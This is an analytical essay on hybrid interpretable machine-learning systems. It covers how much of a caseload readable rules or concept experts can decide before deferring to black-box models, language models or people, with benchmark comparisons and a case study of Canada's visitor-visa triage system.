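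The formulas helped the researchers find a fault in a network they had trained to tell water birds from land birds. In most of the training pictures, the background matched the bird. The network was right on 96% of water birds shown on water but 67% of those shown on land. When it mistook a water bird for a land bird, the formula included the concept "forest", a sign that it was relying on the background. After the researchers removed the background information from the network and repeated the procedure, the experts' accuracy was between 89% and 91% on both groups.

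Ghosh, Yu and Batmanghelich (2023), in *Distilling BlackBox to Interpretable models for Efficient Transfer Learning*, applied the method to five findings in 220,763 chest X-rays. The experts covered 90% to 97% of test images. AUROC here is the chance that an image with the finding gets a higher score than one without it. The experts' AUROC equalled the black box's or exceeded it by up to two points but, as before, this figure leaves out the hardest images. When those images were included, the AUROC for fluid around the lungs was 0.91, compared with 0.92 for the black box.

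When a disease is rare, a system can reach high coverage while deferring almost everyone who has it. Only about 750 of 24,000 test images showed pneumonia, so a system could reach 97% coverage by deciding nearly all the healthy cases and few of the ill ones. The researchers had seen the opposite: the first experts took all the images with disease and did not account for differences between patients. They therefore set a separate minimum for each class. Total coverage still doesn't show how many ill patients received a concept-based decision.

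The simple experts needed little computation to adapt to another hospital's images. The researchers retrained the experts from the first three rounds on small samples, between 2.5% and 15% of the new hospital's training data. For two of the three findings they tested, the adapted experts outperformed a black box retrained on the same images by about 5% on average. With the smallest sample, retraining the black box took more than 100,000 times as much computation as retraining the experts.

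### Asking a person about a single concept

All the systems described so far defer whole cases. With a concept bottleneck, a person can supply just one uncertain concept and leave the rest to the model. In the deferring concept bottleneck models of Pugnana and colleagues, each concept and the final label can be deferred separately. The training loss sums the errors on the concepts and the label, plus a penalty of λ for each deferral.

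The best rule for each concept is therefore the rule for a fallible recipient. With λ = 0.1, a model that has an 80% chance of being right about the shape of a bird's bill should ask a person only if that person has a better than 90% chance. The loss weights all concepts equally, so the model may ask about a feature that doesn't affect the answer. It also applies the same penalty to asking for a concept as to asking for a final label, although Pugnana and colleagues expect concepts to be easier for people to supply.

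In one example, a sparrow is partly hidden by grass, and the model defers five of its 112 concepts to a person. They include details of the underparts, back and bill, which are hard to make out. The model misidentifies the species on its own but identifies it correctly with the person's answers. The person answers five questions instead of 112, and the list of deferred concepts shows what was difficult about the image.

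Pugnana and colleagues tested the system on three data sets:

- **Artificial data with perfect experts.** At λ = 0.05 the model supplied 30% of final labels, and at λ = 0.15 it supplied 83%. A black box that could defer only the final label supplied 6% and 55% at the same charges. The system's accuracy fell as the charge rose but stayed above that of a concept model that could not defer.
- **Everyday photographs.** The 16 concepts could not separate some classes, such as deer and cats. When deferral was free, the system was right on 98.4% of images and the model supplied 81.6% of the final labels. Allowing deferral only for concepts, or only for labels, gave about 91% or 92%. At λ = 0.5 the full system's accuracy fell to 82.9%, below the 87.8% of the black box with deferral.
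- **Birds, with fallible answers about concepts.** The model supplied 75% of final labels at λ = 0.1 and 89% at λ = 0.5. Being able to defer concepts made no clear difference to accuracy, because people's answers about them were often no better than the model's.

The result for everyday photographs depends on simulated people who never made a mistake about a concept. The 81.6% coverage counts every image whose final label came from the model, even if a person supplied some of the concepts behind it, so the model may have decided a smaller share without help. A fair account of the human effort would also include the number of concepts deferred per image.

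### Rules that a language model corrects

Language models can contribute general knowledge that a small data set lacks. Koebler, Thon and Buettner (2025), in *MoRE-LLM*, use one to correct rules for tabular data. Their system starts with an ordinary black box, either a small neural network or a logistic regression, and repeats four steps:

1. It picks eight training cases that the black box still decides. The black box is most certain about four of them and least certain about the other four.
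2. For each case, an existing method called Anchors finds a rule that reproduces the black box's answer on similar cases.
3. A language model, GPT-4, edits the rules. It may change a threshold, drop a condition or reverse the prediction. It then removes rules that contradict one another or general knowledge, and records its reasons.
4. A gate learns to use the rules as often as possible without letting the training loss rise more than 10% above that of the original black box. The black box trains at the same time and can specialise in the other cases.

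One rule predicted diabetes for people over 41 with a glucose level above 126 and a body mass index above 35.3. GPT-4 raised the age to 45, on the grounds that the risk increases particularly after that age, and lowered the body mass index to 30, the usual threshold for obesity. Since such edits may be wrong for the population in the data, the gate can leave an edited rule unused. After training, the system no longer needs the language model.

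The paper uses "coverage" for the share of test cases that match a rule and "usage" for the share where the gate relies on a rule. The paper's "usage" corresponds to coverage as defined in the first section. The table gives both after three repetitions.

| Data and black box | Matched, without GPT-4 | Used, without GPT-4 | Matched, with GPT-4 | Used, with GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income, logistic regression | 77% | 2% | 56% | 14% |
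| Credit, logistic regression | 72% | 6% | 54% | 15% |
| Diabetes, logistic regression | 89% | 20% | 79% | 41% |
| Income, neural network | 72% | 10% | 66% | 13% |
| Credit, neural network | 62% | 17% | 49% | 12% |
| Diabetes, neural network | 80% | 24% | 64% | 14% |

Rules matched between 49% and 89% of cases, but the gate used them for only 2% to 41%. On the income data with a neural network and GPT-4, about four in five people who matched a rule still got a black-box decision. A developer who reported only the match rate would greatly overstate how many people received a transparent decision.

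Koebler and colleagues conclude that GPT-4's corrections increased the use of rules. With logistic regression, rule use rose on all three data sets, but with the neural network it rose on one and fell on two. The corrections shortened the lists from about 20 rules to between 8 and 15. On the credit data, the hybrid with a neural network and GPT-4 was 69% accurate, compared with 75% for the network alone and 70% for a readable list of three rules that decided every case. On the diabetes data, the hybrid with logistic regression did better, reaching 78% accuracy with eight rules and a black box, but the readable part decided fewer than half the cases.

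GPT-4 dates from 2023 and much stronger models have long superseded it, so these results are weak evidence of how well a current model would correct the rules. But a better model would not necessarily raise usage much, because the gate compares the rules with the black box on the training data. It still favors the black box over a medically sensible rule if the black box predicts those records better.

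### Rules that a language model writes

More recent systems have a language model write the rules. In *Coding LLMs Can Be Harnessed to Learn Interpretable Models from Data*, a 2026 paper, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite is given up to 100 sampled records and writes a short Python function that picks out a group of people with the same outcome. The function may contain only conditions joined by "and", so it is an if-then rule. Before choosing a rule, the model can make up to six calls to a tool that counts how many training examples of each class a candidate rule matches.

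Such rules take little compute to run because the language model is used only before the first decision. *From Stochastic Answers to Verifiable Reasoning* (2026) describes a system for judging company founders that calls the language model once per round of learning, whether it assesses 1,000 founders or 100,000. A rule also always gives the same answer for the same founder, and a programmer can inspect and correct it.

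*RuleChef* (Kovács, Verdha and Recski, 2026) does this for text, using the language model Kimi-K2.6 to write regular expressions, which are patterns of characters that a program searches for. The main test was to find personal information in decisions of the European Court of Human Rights. One pattern matches "no." followed by two groups of digits separated by a slash, the format of the court's case numbers.

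The language model's first rules had an F1 score of 74 for dates, quantities and codes, but only 7 for names, places, organisations and other items defined by meaning. F1 combines the share of marked passages that are correct with the share of correct passages that the rules find. Showing the model its mistakes and asking for repairs raised the score for items defined by meaning to 38, but lowered the score for dates, quantities and codes to 63 because the model wrote patterns that fitted the examples too closely. When the system accepted only repairs that passed a check on separate examples, the scores rose to 84 for dates, quantities and codes and 44 for items defined by meaning.

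The system also guards against rules with little evidence by ranking conflicting rules on the Wilson lower bound, a cautious estimate of their precision. At the usual 95% level, a rule that was right on 2 of 2 matches gets an estimate of 34%, while one that was right on 95 of 100 gets 89%. One rule in the data was right on both of its matches. It was meant to find quantities, but it turned out to match case numbers as well.

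The learned rules took about 0.6 milliseconds per passage, compared with roughly 1,500 for asking a language model directly. They beat the language model on dates, quantities and codes, and did worse on items defined by meaning. On the court's full decisions, 22 rules found 72% of the personal information, compared with 92% for a neural network trained for the task.

### When a language model takes the remaining cases

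These rules can also form the first part of a hybrid that defers to a language model. RuleChef has a mode for organisations that already use a language model for every request. It collects the model's answers, learns rules that reproduce them, and then sends matching requests to the rules and the rest to the language model. The organisation can restrict this to rules whose measured precision exceeds a threshold. If the language model's answers are the only labels, that precision measures agreement with the model, and the rules may copy its mistakes.

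The cost of such a system is simple to estimate. If every case goes through the first part and a share of them goes on to the language model, then

relative cost = (cost of first part ÷ cost of language model) + share passed on

Rules cost almost nothing to run, so a system that decides 70% of requests by rule costs about 30% as much as the language model alone. *Benchmarking System One decision models against trained classifiers and language models* (2026) gives figures for systems whose first part is a small opaque model. One such model sorted users' requests by purpose and passed the 30% it was least confident about to a larger model. The pair matched the larger model's accuracy of 94.2% at 37% of its cost. Another small model passed on 56% of its decisions, and that pair cost 8% more than the large model alone, with no gain in accuracy. We can't tell from these results how many cases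 readable rules could decide.

The most informative test with rules comes from a logistics company. In *Trace2Policy*, Zha, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied appeals about who was liable for damaged parcels. They recorded how two expert auditors worked, had a language model turn the records into written rules, then grouped the rules' mistakes and corrected them. The final program, 1,193 lines of Python, approved any appeal that its other rules could not resolve, so it never called a language model. Human auditors still reviewed every case.

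The researchers then removed the automatic approval and sent the unresolved cases to the language model Claude Opus 4.6. The last column shows the change in accuracy divided by the share of cases passed on, which gives the difference in accuracy on those cases alone.

| Appeals | Approving everything | Rules with automatic approval | Rules, then language model | Share passed on | Difference on those cases |
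|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 993 used in development | 74.6% | 79.6% | 78.6% | 13.3% | −8 points |
| 1,462 held back | 76.6% | 77.3% | 74.4% | 15.6% | −19 points |
| 894 from a recent week | 74.6% | 76.8% | 72.5% | 19.7% | −22 points |

The rules therefore covered between 80% and 87% of appeals, but the language model did worse on the rest than a rule that approved them all. Zha and colleagues attribute this entirely to the model wrongly rejecting appeals in a caseload where about three quarters deserve approval. The figures only partly support this explanation, because in the recent week correct decisions fell by about 38 while wrongful rejections rose by only ten.

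The rules' own advantage is also modest. On the appeals held back from development, they were 0.7 points more accurate than approving everything, well within the margin of error. They were still more useful than approving everything because they found some of the appeals that deserved rejection. On a separate set of 139 cases, the same program scored 74.1%, and the language model without the rules scored 82.7%. A company could not have predicted the winner of one test from the other, so it needs to measure the language model on the cases it would actually receive.

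*Hybrid AI Patterns* (Handschuh, Wiegand and Raichle, 2026) recommends a more cautious arrangement. In its example, rules admit one university applicant, refuse another and reach no conclusion about a third. A language model then writes an assessment of the third applicant as a note for an admissions officer, who makes the decision. If the model repeatedly gives the same verdict on similar cases, it can draft a new rule for a person to approve, so the rules should cover more cases over time.

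They insist that the deferral rule must never rely on the language model's own confidence. They allow it to use a precision measured for each model and task, which is close to the earlier advice to test a threshold on held-out cases. They have not yet measured how well this arrangement works, and propose that a proper test report the share of cases passed on, the accuracy of the rules and the cost per decision.

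Their measurements of related designs suggest that executing rules separately from the language model is useful when there are many questions, but unnecessary for simple tasks. In simulated interviews with up to 48 questions, a language model with the rules in its prompt was right in at least 58 of 60 runs, about as good as a system that executed the rules separately. With 96 questions, the language model was right in only 31 of 60 runs, while the system with separate rules made no mistakes. For a simple review of five documents, the language model alone was right every time and cost 0.28 cents, compared with 0.72 cents for the hybrid.

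### Who checks the concepts?

A rule over concepts is only as transparent as the network that detects them. The man in the COMPAS example can check his age and prior crimes against a public record. If a rule identifies a bird by its grey legs, a reader can check the photograph for grey legs but cannot find out why the network detected them. The rule actually tests whether the network detected grey legs, so two birds with equally grey legs can get different answers. The explanation is therefore sufficient only if it is stated in terms of the network's output.

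Detector errors also compound. Ghosh and colleagues kept a concept if its detector reached an accuracy or AUROC of 70% on validation images. If a formula uses five concepts and each detector is independently right 95% of the time, all five are right in 77% of cases. At 70%, all five are right in only 17%. Even when an error doesn't change the answer, it gives the reader a false reason for it. In Route, Interpret, Repeat, a wrong concept can also send the image to the wrong part of the system, because the selectors use the same concepts as the experts.

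If the detectors and the final model are trained together, the score for a concept such as "grey legs" can come to include other hints about the species, a problem known as concept leakage. Pugnana and colleagues avoid it by training the two separately, which usually lowers accuracy slightly. The labels used to train the detectors may still be unreliable. In the chest X-ray study, another program had extracted them from radiologists' reports.

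Rules written in plain English can have the same weakness. In the 2026 paper *Structured Prompt Optimization Advances Globally and Locally Interpretable Learning from Complex Text*, a language model reads one rule and one report at a time and decides whether the rule applies, or abstains if it cannot tell. Anyone can read the rule, but the language model decides which cases it covers. Trace2Policy's Python code states its conditions explicitly, but some of its inputs come from images and an automatic detector.

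This problem is less serious when a person can check the concept independently. A doctor can look for fluid on an X-ray, and an applicant can dispute a false statement about her income. For text, Handschuh and colleagues require the language model to support each fact with a quotation, and a program checks that the quotation appears word for word in the document. This catches invented quotations, but not passages that the model overlooked or misread. The check can also reject correct facts. A small open model that quoted badly extracted 45% of the information correctly with the check and 60% without it.

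## How much coverage is reached on benchmarks

Most published coverage figures come from public data tables, such as census records, credit files and medical measurements. Frost and colleagues ran the broadest test, on 13 data sets with yes-or-no outcomes. For each one, they chose the opaque model that did best in cross-validation and learned a rule list to go in front of it. They kept as many rules as possible without raising the validation error by more than half a percentage point. They repeated this on ten random splits of the data.

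Across the data sets, the rules decided an average of 68.6% of test cases, with a median of 80.1% and a range of 12.4% to 99.9%. The median loss of accuracy was 0.2 points. The table shows six of the data sets.

| Task | Records | Opaque model alone | Hybrid | Coverage | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 270 | 82.1% | 81.9% | 12.4% | 1 |
| Spam email (Spambase) | 4,601 | 95.6% | 94.4% | 90.6% | 20 |
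| Income above $50,000 (Adult) | 32,561 | 84.0% | 83.5% | 89.6% | 21 |
| Credit risk (FICO) | 10,459 | 72.3% | 72.1% | 98.4% | 28 |
| Response to a bank's sales call | 41,188 | 89.9% | 89.8% | 99.1% | 9 |
| Re-offending (COMPAS) | 6,907 | 66.8% | 66.6% | 99.9% | 15 |

Heart disease has the lowest coverage, probably because the data set has only 270 records. With fewer than 200 validation cases, one extra mistake raises the error rate by more than half a percentage point, so the rules were probably allowed no extra mistakes on the heart data. Small size may also explain the 17.5% coverage on a set of 351 radar signals.

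On the spam data, the rules passed the validation check but lost 1.2 points of accuracy on test data. Misclassified emails rose from 44 to 56 per thousand, an increase of more than a quarter. A limit of half a point allows a much larger relative increase in errors for a model that is wrong on 4% of cases than for one that is wrong on a third of them, like the COMPAS model.

Coverage also depends on the kind of transparent model used. Frost and colleagues repeated the test with decision trees that deferred the cases in their least accurate leaves, and average coverage was about 60%. On the spam data, the tree covered only 3.2% of emails, though the hybrid with the tree was 0.7 points more accurate than the one with the rule list. On a data set of poisonous and edible mushrooms, the rule list stopped after one rule, which covered 26.5% of cases. A tree with 15 rules classified every mushroom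 correctly, so a readable model could also handle the cases that the rule list deferred. The "opaque" model selected by cross-validation was itself a decision tree, so the rule list was deferring those cases to a tree.

High coverage can require a long list of rules. In an example for mammograms, three rules covered 63% of cases, and one of them classified round masses with a clear outline as benign. The mammogram lists in the main test covered 95.3% of cases with 15 rules. The FICO lists needed 28 rules. A complete explanation for someone who matches only the last rule includes that the other 27 did not apply, but that person counts toward coverage the same as someone who matches the first rule.

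### How quickly accuracy falls

Wang and Lin measured accuracy across the full range of coverage on four data sets. They tested hybrid rule sets and hybrid linear models. The linear models add up weighted features, decide the cases with a high or low total, and defer those in between. The opaque models were random forests, AdaBoost and XGBoost, a widely used kind of boosted trees. For comparison, the table includes the best fully transparent tree or rule model with fewer than 30 rules or leaves.

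| Data set | Best opaque model | Best tree or rule model | Hybrid's accuracy as coverage rises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income (Adult) | 86.2% | 85.0% | Almost level up to 50% coverage |
| Juvenile delinquency | 90.4% | 88.6% | Level or slightly higher up to 80%, then a rapid fall |
| Acceptance of a shop coupon | 77.4% | 67.8% | Steady fall |
| Frisking by New York police | 70.2% | 67.9% | Steady fall |

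Only the first two data sets allowed high coverage without a loss of accuracy. On the delinquency data, two rules with a total of seven conditions decided 80.0% of cases, and the system was right on 90.6%, compared with 90.4% for XGBoost alone. The difference is about two of the roughly 800 young people in the test set, so the system matched XGBoost but did not clearly beat it. A hybrid linear model covered 85.5% with the same accuracy. On the coupon and police data, every increase in coverage lowered accuracy.

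Ferry and colleagues found a similar plateau, up to about 70% coverage, with HybridCORELS on the Adult and Texas employment data. It appeared with all three kinds of tree ensemble they used as the opaque model.

Results on text were weaker. Wang and Lin predicted whether readers would vote a Yelp review of a doctor useful, with about half of the 25,901 reviews in each class. One hybrid covered 64.9% of the test reviews and was right on 60.5%, only about ten points better than guessing. A reader can easily check whether a review meets one of its rules but would struggle to say whether the rule is reasonable. For example, one rule marks a review as useful if it contains "age" but not "worth". Coverage is therefore less useful here than it would be with medical rules.

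Another test used words from critics' reviews to predict whether films would make a profit of more than 30% over their budgets. At low coverage, the hybrid rule sets slightly outperformed an opaque model that used more than 2,000 terms, but the test set had only 124 films, so a single film changes the accuracy by 0.8 percentage points.

Wang and Lin also tested a more realistic case, using records of 12,907 patients, 8.5% of whom developed cardiovascular disease within ten years. Five rules with 19 conditions in total covered 51% of patients. The paper gives the system's accuracy as 74%, but this is probably its AUROC, which measures how well it ranks patients by risk, since predicting "no disease" for everyone would be 91.5% accurate. If so, half of the patients got a transparent estimate, and the system's AUROC was only 0.02 to 0.03 below the random forest's 0.766.

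### One data set, four answers

Several studies have used the Adult data, which makes it possible to compare coverage figures directly. They range from 13% to almost 90%.

| Study | Coverage | System accuracy | Opaque model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frost and colleagues | 89.6% | 83.5% | 84.0% (boosted trees) |
| Wang and Lin, one example | 71.6% | 85.0% | 85.6% (AdaBoost) |
| Ferry and colleagues | About 70% | Same as the opaque model | Three kinds of tree ensemble |
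| Koebler and colleagues | 13% | 84% | 85% (neural network) |

Coverage varies partly because the studies gave up different amounts of accuracy. Ferry and colleagues' HybridCORELS reached 70% coverage with no loss of accuracy, while Frost and colleagues allowed a loss of half a percentage point. HybridCORELS would presumably cover more than 70% if it were allowed the same loss.

The strength of the opaque model probably matters more. Frost and colleagues' boosted trees were right on 84.0% of cases, while Wang and Lin's XGBoost reached 86.2%. Even a single readable decision tree reached 85.0% in Wang and Lin's tests. The studies prepared the data differently and used different test sets, so the comparison is rough. But the gap between the two opaque models is more than four times the half-point tolerance. A system with 83.5% accuracy would be 2.7 points below an opaque model at 86.2%, well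 outside that tolerance.

The available rules also differed. Ferry and colleagues used 300 candidate rules, each with at most two conditions and with fixed ranges for numerical features. Frost and colleagues also used at most two conditions on these data, but their algorithm could set a threshold anywhere. Wang and Lin allowed longer rules, and their example has only two rules, one of which predicts an income below $50,000 for unmarried people aged 41 or under who work less than 40 hours a week and have no capital gains.

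The 13% figure is the usage reported earlier for MoRE-LLM with GPT-4 and a neural network. Its rules matched 66% of cases, which is close to the coverage in two of the other studies, so most of the difference is due to the gate.

The gate is cautious partly because of how Koebler and colleagues measured loss. They let the training loss rise by 10%, using log loss, which is −ln(p) when the system gives the true answer a probability of p. Their rules give all-or-nothing answers. Suppose a rule is wrong on 10% of its cases and the gate gives it 99% of the weight. On each mistake, the true answer gets a probability of at most 0.01, so the loss is at least 4.6. Averaged over all the rule's cases, its mistakes add a loss of at least 0.46, as much as the neural network's entire average loss on the Adult data. Under a limit on accuracy, the same rule would look good, because the network is wrong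 on 15% of cases overall.

### Why high coverage can mislead

When one outcome is much more common than the other, rules can cover most people just by predicting it. Frost and colleagues do not report how many of the bank's clients accepted the offer in its sales calls, but in the public data set of the same size, about 11% did. Predicting "no" for everyone would therefore be about 88.7% accurate, and the boosted trees were only 1.2 points better. A tolerance of half a point lets the rules lose about 40% of that advantage, so the 99.1% coverage in the table is much less impressive than it looks.

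In Wang and Lin's Adult example, both rules predict an income below $50,000, which is true of about three quarters of people in the data. The rules cover 71.6% of cases, but AdaBoost makes every prediction of a higher income. This might be acceptable to a lender that has to explain only refusals, but the rules would not help people who wanted to challenge a high-income prediction.

The cardiovascular rules have a related weakness. One of the two rules for "positive" cases covers 20% of patients, but only 13% of them are expected to develop the disease. The rule is useful for estimating risk, but as a yes-or-no prediction it would be wrong for most of these patients. A developer could guard against such problems by reporting coverage separately for each predicted outcome and comparing the system with one that always predicts the more common outcome.

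Most of the benchmarks are also small and old. Seven of Frost and colleagues' 13 data sets have fewer than 5,000 records. The Adult data come from the 1994 US census. Rules can match complex models more easily on a few hundred records with a dozen features than on a modern hospital's full records.

The opaque models used in these benchmarks have changed little. Ferry and colleagues used only tree ensembles, and Wang and Lin used them for all their tabular data. In 2026, Jabbar Zare and colleagues still used a random forest, with trees at most ten levels deep, on COMPAS, Adult and census employment data. These results show how often rules can replace a random forest, which is no longer always the strongest competitor.

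### Would a stronger opaque model reduce coverage?

The newer competitors are tabular foundation models, neural networks pretrained on many other tables. Such a model takes the labelled rows of a new table as input and makes predictions without further training. *TabPFN-2.5* (2025) reports that its model outperforms tuned tree ensembles and matches a combination of many methods tuned automatically for four hours. *TabTune* (2025) puts the typical gain in accuracy over boosted trees at two to four percentage points, which is four to eight times Frost and colleagues' tolerance.

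No published study appears to have used one of these models as the opaque part of a rule-based hybrid. Simple arithmetic gives some idea of what would happen. Rearranging the earlier formula for the change in system accuracy gives

highest coverage = tolerated loss ÷ average shortfall on covered cases

On the Adult data, Frost and colleagues' rules covered 89.6% of cases and lowered overall accuracy by half a point, a shortfall of about 0.56 points on the covered cases. If a new opaque model were two points more accurate on those cases, the shortfall would grow to about 2.56 points, and a tolerance of half a point overall would allow coverage of only about 20%. The real fall in coverage would probably be smaller, because the developer could keep the rules with the smallest shortfall and drop the others. Coverage would not have to fall if the new model improved only on the difficult cases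 that the rules already deferred. The effect on coverage therefore depends on which cases new models improve on, and average scores do not show this.

Frost and colleagues' two versions of the bank data come close to a natural experiment, because both have 41,188 records and the same task, but one has 57 features and the other 63. Boosted trees were right on 89.9% of cases in the smaller version and 91.7% in the larger one, while the rule list's coverage fell from 99.1% to 66.6%. The rule list lost coverage on cases that another readable model could handle, since a decision tree with 32 rules covered every case in the larger version with 91.3% accuracy, within half a point of the boosted trees. The stronger opaque model therefore does not seem to fully explain the drop in coverage.

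Foundation models also don't always beat tree ensembles. *Light-Weight Benchmarks Reveal the Hidden Hardware Cost of Zero-Shot Tabular Foundation Models* (2025) found no significant difference between two foundation models and three kinds of tree ensemble. But it used only four data sets, and with five models ranked, two models' average ranks had to differ by more than three places to count as significant.

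A more detailed comparison in *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026) suggests that which model scores higher depends on the size of the data set. On the smaller diabetes and heart data sets, the foundation model TabICL scored 0.845 and 0.904, compared with 0.828 and 0.885 for XGBoost, though these gaps are within the variation between runs. On two large collections of intensive-care records, XGBoost scored higher, by 0.819 to 0.800 and 0.792 to 0.771. If this pattern holds, coverage is more likely to decrease on small tables like those that make up half of Frost and colleagues' test than on large hospital data sets.

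### Is the opaque part needed at all?

Rudin's objection to hybrids is strongest where coverage is highest. If rules can decide 98% of cases with almost no loss of accuracy, an institution could let a transparent model decide the other 2% as well and drop the opaque model. Three of Frost and colleagues' data sets fit this description: COMPAS, FICO and the smaller version of the bank data.

The developer could replace the opaque model in these cases with a last line in the rule list that gives every remaining case the more common outcome among them. That line would be right at least half the time. Even if the opaque model had been right on every one of these cases, accuracy would fall by at most half of the uncovered share, or 0.8 percentage points for FICO, 0.45 for the bank data and 0.05 for COMPAS. The real losses would be smaller, because the opaque models were far from perfect. For COMPAS,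 the opaque model decides about one person in a thousand, and keeping it has no obvious benefit.

Rudin has raised a broader form of the objection, calling the trade-off between accuracy and transparency a myth. Ferry and colleagues reply that hybrids turn it into "something we measure and optimize". A hybrid's curve extends to full coverage, so a developer can see whether giving the last few per cent of cases to the transparent model lowers accuracy. On COMPAS it hardly does, and the developer can remove the opaque part. On the coupon data, the best fully transparent model of any kind was almost ten points less accurate than AdaBoost.

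Wang and Lin have this second sort of problem in mind, and they consider it more common on complicated tasks. But the coupon data also offer little support for hybrids, because accuracy fell steadily as soon as the rules took over any cases. A hybrid is most useful in between, when a transparent model does worse overall but just as well on a large, identifiable group of cases. The delinquency data fit this description if the transparent model has to be a short rule list. Two models with more than 300 terms each did slightly better than the opaque models there, but Wang and Lin reasonably regard them as too large to read.

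In the cardiovascular example, the value of a hybrid also depends on what the user finds readable. A linear model with 19 features gave every patient a transparent estimate, while some of the hybrid rule sets had a lower AUROC and covered less than half of the patients. A user who can accept a 19-term sum has no reason to use those hybrids. Wang and Lin point out that some users would find the multiplication and addition too complicated and prefer a few rules. They suggest plotting every model that a user finds acceptable on the same chart, so that the user can compare a hybrid with the other transparent models as well as the black box.

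Recent medical evidence supports Rudin in at least one difficult setting. In *Translation of Black-Box Clinical Prediction Models into Standalone Transparent Nomograms*, Pigot, Lisboa and colleagues (2026) used data on 50,356 heart transplant patients to predict who would die within a year. They turned five existing models, including a neural network, a random forest and XGBoost, into nomograms, which are charts for scoring each factor and adding up the points. They trained the models on transplants from 2000 to 2016 and tested them on those from 2020 to 2022.

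Each nomogram had to keep at least 90% of its original model's advantage over chance. Chance is an AUROC of 0.5, so if the original model had an AUROC of 0.646, the nomogram's had to be above 0.631 with statistical confidence. All five nomograms passed. Two kinds of transparent model that the researchers trained from scratch reached 0.645 and 0.647, as good as the best of the original models. Pigot and colleagues conclude that this task did not require a black box.

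The five nomograms that passed had between 9 and 30 terms, and the longest included ten terms that combined two factors. When the researchers cut them to between 5 and 11 terms and refitted them, only two of the five still met the standard. A doctor who wants something as short as a five-rule list might therefore still face a trade-off between length and performance. No model does well on this task, with AUROCs between 0.62 and 0.65. On COMPAS and FICO, too, even the opaque models are wrong on more than a quarter of cases.

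Transparent models do worse in broader comparisons. *TabFlex* (2025), which introduces another foundation model, reports that single decision trees and linear models were significantly less accurate than that model, even on 98 data sets chosen for being simple. But these are among the weakest transparent models. The best ones in the transplant study could represent curved effects and combinations of two factors.

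Some researchers are trying to make the foundation models themselves easier to inspect. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (Miftachov, Charron and Valentin, 2026) replaces the final step of such models so that every prediction is a weighted average of the outcomes of past cases. The resulting models performed about as well as existing foundation models on 55 data sets. A loan applicant could see which earlier applicants counted most in her case, but the weights still depend on a neural network's measure of similarity, which nobody can read. By the standard used for rule lists, this model would still be the opaque part of a hybrid system.

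## How much coverage is reached in use: visas and medicine

In the benchmark systems, the rules could predict either outcome, but institutions that apply readable rules to real people often allow them only one. Canada's visa rules can approve part of an application but never refuse it. The Ottawa ankle rules can spare a patient an X-ray but cannot diagnose a fracture. Doctors can use a points score called 2HELPS2B to decide to stop monitoring a patient's brain activity after an hour, but not to diagnose a seizure. This is one-sided automation, in which the transparent part may make only one kind of decision and defers every other case, here to an officer, an X-ray or more hours of monitoring.

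### Canada's visitor visas

Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC), the federal immigration department, began using its system in 2018 for online visitor visa applications from China and India. According to IRCC's *AI and Automation for Immigration Decisions* (2026), a briefing note for the minister, a third model has handled applications from all other countries since January 2022. Nalbandian (2021), in *Using Machine-Learning to Triage Canada's Temporary Resident Visa Applications*, interviewed officials and describes four steps:

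1. Rules written by experienced visa officers pick out complex files, for instance those with signs of criminality or a child travelling alone. These go straight to an officer.
2. Rules learned from past applications sort the remaining files into three tiers. Tier 1 holds the simplest, such as a returning visitor with a good travel history.
3. The system approves the eligibility of Tier 1 applicants, meaning that they meet the requirements for the visa. Officers assess eligibility for Tiers 2 and 3.
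4. An officer checks every applicant for security, criminal and other grounds of exclusion, then makes the final decision.

The learned rules come from a decision tree. Meurrens Law's *Artificial Intelligence and Canadian Immigration*, which draws on internal records released under access-to-information law, describes software that tried millions of combinations of applicants' characteristics and kept those that consistently led to the same outcome. The tree's end points do not overlap, so each application meets the conditions of only one learned rule. Visa officers reviewed and approved every rule that places applications in Tier 1, and the system cannot change its rules by itself.

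IRCC considered opaque models and decided against them. *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) studied a review in which Canada's National Research Council praised the tree's transparency but recommended also trying random forests and neural networks. IRCC kept the tree because it was easier to explain. An official told Nalbandian that the black box had not performed much better. Deferred files therefore go only to people, and in a parliamentary answer published by openparliament.ca (2024) the government stated that its systems "do not use opaque AI".

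IRCC does not appear to have published the share of applicants whose eligibility the system approves. IRCC's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy* gives a figure of more than 7 million applications assessed, but this covers several immigration programmes and includes files that the rules referred to officers. Measured by final decisions, coverage is zero, because an officer makes every one. However, for the electronic travel authorization, which most visitors from visa-exempt countries need, the rules can give final approval in some cases, according to IRCC's *Uses of technology across the department*.

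The approval rate puts a rough ceiling on how many visa applicants the rules could approve. A system that may only approve can settle the cases that deserve approval, plus any that it approves by mistake:

highest coverage = share of cases that deserve the permitted decision ÷ (1 − error rate among settled cases)

Officers approved about 50% of visitor visa applications between January and July 2025, according to Moving2Canada (2025), an immigration website. With an error rate of 1%, coverage could not exceed 50.5%. The true ceiling on eligibility approvals is somewhat higher, because some refused applicants were eligible but failed the security or criminal checks. The ceiling also changes with policy. Refusals were a relatively small share of the data in the National Research Council's review, so the rules could have approved a larger share of applicants then than in 2025.

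To check the approvals, IRCC sends 10% of Tier 1 files each day to officers who do not know that the system has approved them. Nalbandian reports that the officers agreed with the system 99% of the time from launch to February 2020. The check is well designed, but it measures agreement with officers rather than correctness, and the tree learned from officers' decisions. It also covers only approvals, so it cannot find simple applications that the rules wrongly left in Tier 2 or 3. Those applicants miss out on faster processing. IRCC's *Advanced Data Analytics to Sort and Help Process Temporary Resident Visa Applications* (2022) reports that the system makes the eligibility assessment of simple files 87% faster.

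The one-sided design has helped the system pass official scrutiny. Canada requires an algorithmic impact assessment for such tools, and IRCC's assessment rated this one level 2 out of 4, meaning its effects are moderate and reversible. Das and colleagues note that the assessment rates the effect on people's rights and freedoms as "little to no impact", partly because the system can only approve. The courts have said little so far. In *Luk v. Canada* (2024), as Meurrens Law reports, a Federal Court judge held that using algorithms or AI to process applications does not in itself breach procedural fairness. The ruling does not rule out challenges to particular decisions.

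Critics object that applicants cannot see any of this. The IRCC staff who maintain the rules can read them, but IRCC's *Advanced analytics and automation for processing applications* explains that the department keeps them secret to prevent fraud. Even the officers who decide the cases do not see them. Das and colleagues found applicants on Reddit trying to work out the criteria from one another's results. One asked why officers had refused a friend a transit visa for insufficient funds when the friend had 1,500 Canadian dollars for a four-hour layover.

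Reading the tree could not have answered that question, because an officer made the decision. Under an approve-only system, every decision that IRCC can trace to an exact rule is favourable, and few people ask for an explanation of a favourable decision.

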